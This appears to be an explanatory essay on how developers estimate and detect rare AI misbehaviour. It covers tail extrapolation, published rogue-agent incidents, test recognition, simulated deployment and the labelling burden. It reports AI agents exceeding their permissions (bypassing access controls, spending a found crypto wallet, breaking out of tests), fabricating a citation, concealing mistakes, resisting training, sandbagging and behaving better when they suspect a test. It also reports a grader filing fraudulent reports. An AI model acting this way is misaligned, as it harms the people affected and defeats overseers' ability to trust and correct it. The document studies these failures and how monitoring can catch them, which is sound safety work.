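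Suppose that, among 1,000 test queries, the highest probability p of a dangerous answer is one in 10,000 and the tenth highest is one in a million. The values of −ln p are 9.2 and 13.8, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries should multiply the lowest −ln p by about two thirds. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have a p of about one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 60. The team would get this warning even if it had never seen a dangerous answer.

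The forecast is sensitive to a few measurements. If the highest p had been one in 100,000, the same calculation would give one in 3,000 for the worst of 100,000 queries, which is 50 times lower.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the worst ten, was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safe to release.

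Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute. In a smaller experiment with freely generated answers, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts. It also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where its predictions of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. A model's answer to such a question may not match what it does as an agent.

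The extrapolation assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that the ten worst test queries already lie in the tail. Real attackers adapt, which violates the first assumption. The second fails if a model misbehaves only in response to one unusual trigger, because its responses to other queries don't show how it will respond to the trigger. The experiments also extrapolated to deployments at most 1,000 times the size of the sample, whereas public models answer billions of queries a day.

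The method reduces the number of queries a team must test for deception, but somebody still has to decide whether each answer is deceptive.

### Nineteen published incidents

In 2026 developers began to publish natural examples. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had listed 19 by 16 October. In one case, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital data. In another, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet and spent money from it without permission, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

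OpenAI discovered some of its incidents late or with outside help. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), its staff learned that models had broken out of a test for a second time only when Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, disclosed in July that unknown models had hacked it. Outside researchers documented more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents had made to a German-language wiki. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI had chosen not to publish this case because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". Researchers then found that the agents had reached at least 12 more websites (Nolan, 2026).

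OpenAI responded to the wiki case with a framework for disclosing incidents, which remains voluntary. To appear on its list, an incident must leave a trace, somebody must notice it, and OpenAI must decide to publish it. Nobody knows the probability of any of these steps, so researchers can't reweight the list to estimate how often agents misbehave. Most of the 19 incidents date from May or June. The agents may have behaved worse then, or investigators may have searched those months more thoroughly after the July hack.

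The entries also vary in how many events they cover. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes one entry that covers 27 occasions on which a model wrote itself notes about not being subservient, and another that covers "many" notes about concealing mistakes.

Dangerous examples are also rare in public posts. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a study that found 698 scheming-like cases among more than 180,000 transcripts shared on X, or about 0.4%. The rate across all conversations is probably lower, because people share the ones that surprise them.

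Two other investigations do give a total from which a rate can be calculated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%) during the UK AI Security Institute's tests. This rate applies only to a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards.

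Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a batch of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

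In most of the transcripts, the model had no comparable opportunity to fail, so four in 481 million is not a useful failure rate. Finding all four known incidents also doesn't prove that the search was thorough, because a search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

The published cases are also hard to label the way Smith and colleagues want. One OpenAI model solved a problem with its own code, but its instructions required it to cite a web page and it had none, so it uploaded a file and cited that. It may have been trying to mislead the reader, or training may have taught it that answers without a citation score badly. Labellers can therefore be sure of the label "fabricated a source" but not of "strategic deception".

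A model's stated reasons are not enough to decide how to label its behaviour. N8 Programs (2026), in *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them*, discusses recent cases in which models resisted training or underperformed on purpose, and argues that their reasoning showed no typical malicious motive. A detector should presumably flag these cases if it is meant to catch sabotage, but not if it is meant to catch malice.

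### Tests that models recognise

Because natural examples are so scarce, developers depend on staged tests, which models are good at recognising. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify records of its own behaviour as tests or real use. It correctly labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each type of conventional test, and mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests. Common clues to a test included exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py".

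Recognising a test matters if it changes a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a coding task saying that the task measured agent behaviour. The line reduced the share of attempts in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, but it measured the effect directly.

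A model's good behaviour in a test it recognises is therefore weak evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. Frequent suspicion during tests doesn't by itself show that a model can tell tests from real work, since a model that suspected a test everywhere would behave the same way in both. To find out whether it can tell them apart, developers need to measure suspicion in real use too, as Williams and colleagues did for GPT-5.2.

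A model may also suspect a test without acting on the suspicion. In its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic counted a transcript only if signs of test awareness inside the network were connected to a concrete choice, and 43% of transcripts met this criterion. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how far awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection seems right, because a reader needs to know both the size and the direction of the effect to correct the test results.

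When a model recognises that it is being tested, its bad behaviour is harder to dismiss than its good behaviour. Even if it attacked only because it thought its targets were simulated, it might reason the same way about real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 did this and gave invalid justifications for it. In simulated repetitions, the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure, whatever the model writes about simulations.

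### Tests built from real conversations

Williams and colleagues make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from real conversations. They take a conversation between a user and an existing model, delete everything after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply, which another model labels. After release, they label real conversations in the same way to check how accurately the tests predicted the new model's behaviour.

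The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of ChatGPT models and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between releases, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds that a conventional set of difficult prompts also covered, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. GPT-5.2 classified the simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real ones.

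The forecasts of actual rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, they were about as accurate overall as assuming that rates would not change from the previous model. The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the true figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which they may be able to fix.

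Testing agents presents the same dilemma as testing cars on public roads, because an unreleased agent could do real damage if it repeated old tasks on live systems. Williams and colleagues therefore use another model to simulate the responses of the agent's tools. They gave this model the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A GPT-5.4 judge then picked the simulated record as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these resources, the figure was 11.6%.

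Outsiders can use the method with public conversations, though less accurately. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data.

The failures found in real conversations are mostly mild and fairly common, just as Waymo's logs contained difficult moments but few crashes. Williams and colleagues note that if a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million would have only a 10% chance of including it. They suggest stratified sampling, which requires some idea of which conversations are risky.

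Known incidents can supply some of the missing examples. OpenAI built adversarial tests from failures observed in a long-running agent, and found that improving the agent's performance on them led to safer behaviour in real use. These tests help developers check a fix, but they can't measure how often the agent would fail in other ways.

### Who reads the worst examples

Labelling dangerous text can injure the people who do it. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in *TIME* that a contractor for OpenAI had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label passages about child sexual abuse, murder and torture. All four workers he interviewed said the job had left them mentally scarred. In December 2024, the *Guardian* reported that a psychiatrist had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook content in Kenya. These diagnoses are strong evidence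 that reviewing such material can cause serious harm, but they do not give an injury rate for text labelling, because the moderators were suing their employers and had also seen images and video.

Models now do much of this reading. In Williams and colleagues' study, GPT-5 assigned every label, including those for sexual content. OpenAI uses AI judges to look for misbehaviour across millions of conversations. It found violations of its rules about twice as often in conversations where the user's mood had deteriorated. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts for Anthropic, which would have taken one person about 85 working years at one minute per transcript.

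This spares people a lot of unpleasant reading, but the labels can be wrong. In the hospital-data case, OpenAI's automated grader marked some of the agent's responses correct and others incorrect, and did not consistently flag the intrusion. In another incident on OpenAI's list, a grader itself tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found. According to the documentation for OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a flag means only that somebody should review the agent's actions.

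People therefore still have to check the graders. UK AISI tested its cheating monitor on examples that staff had found by hand, and it treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. A random sample of unflagged conversations would expose staff to little abuse, since nearly all are harmless, but it would seldom include a failure as rare as calculator hacking. To find such failures, staff must read conversations that a looser filter flags, and so read more abusive ones. Showing them only the passages that two graders label differently would reduce this exposure, but would miss the errors that both graders make.
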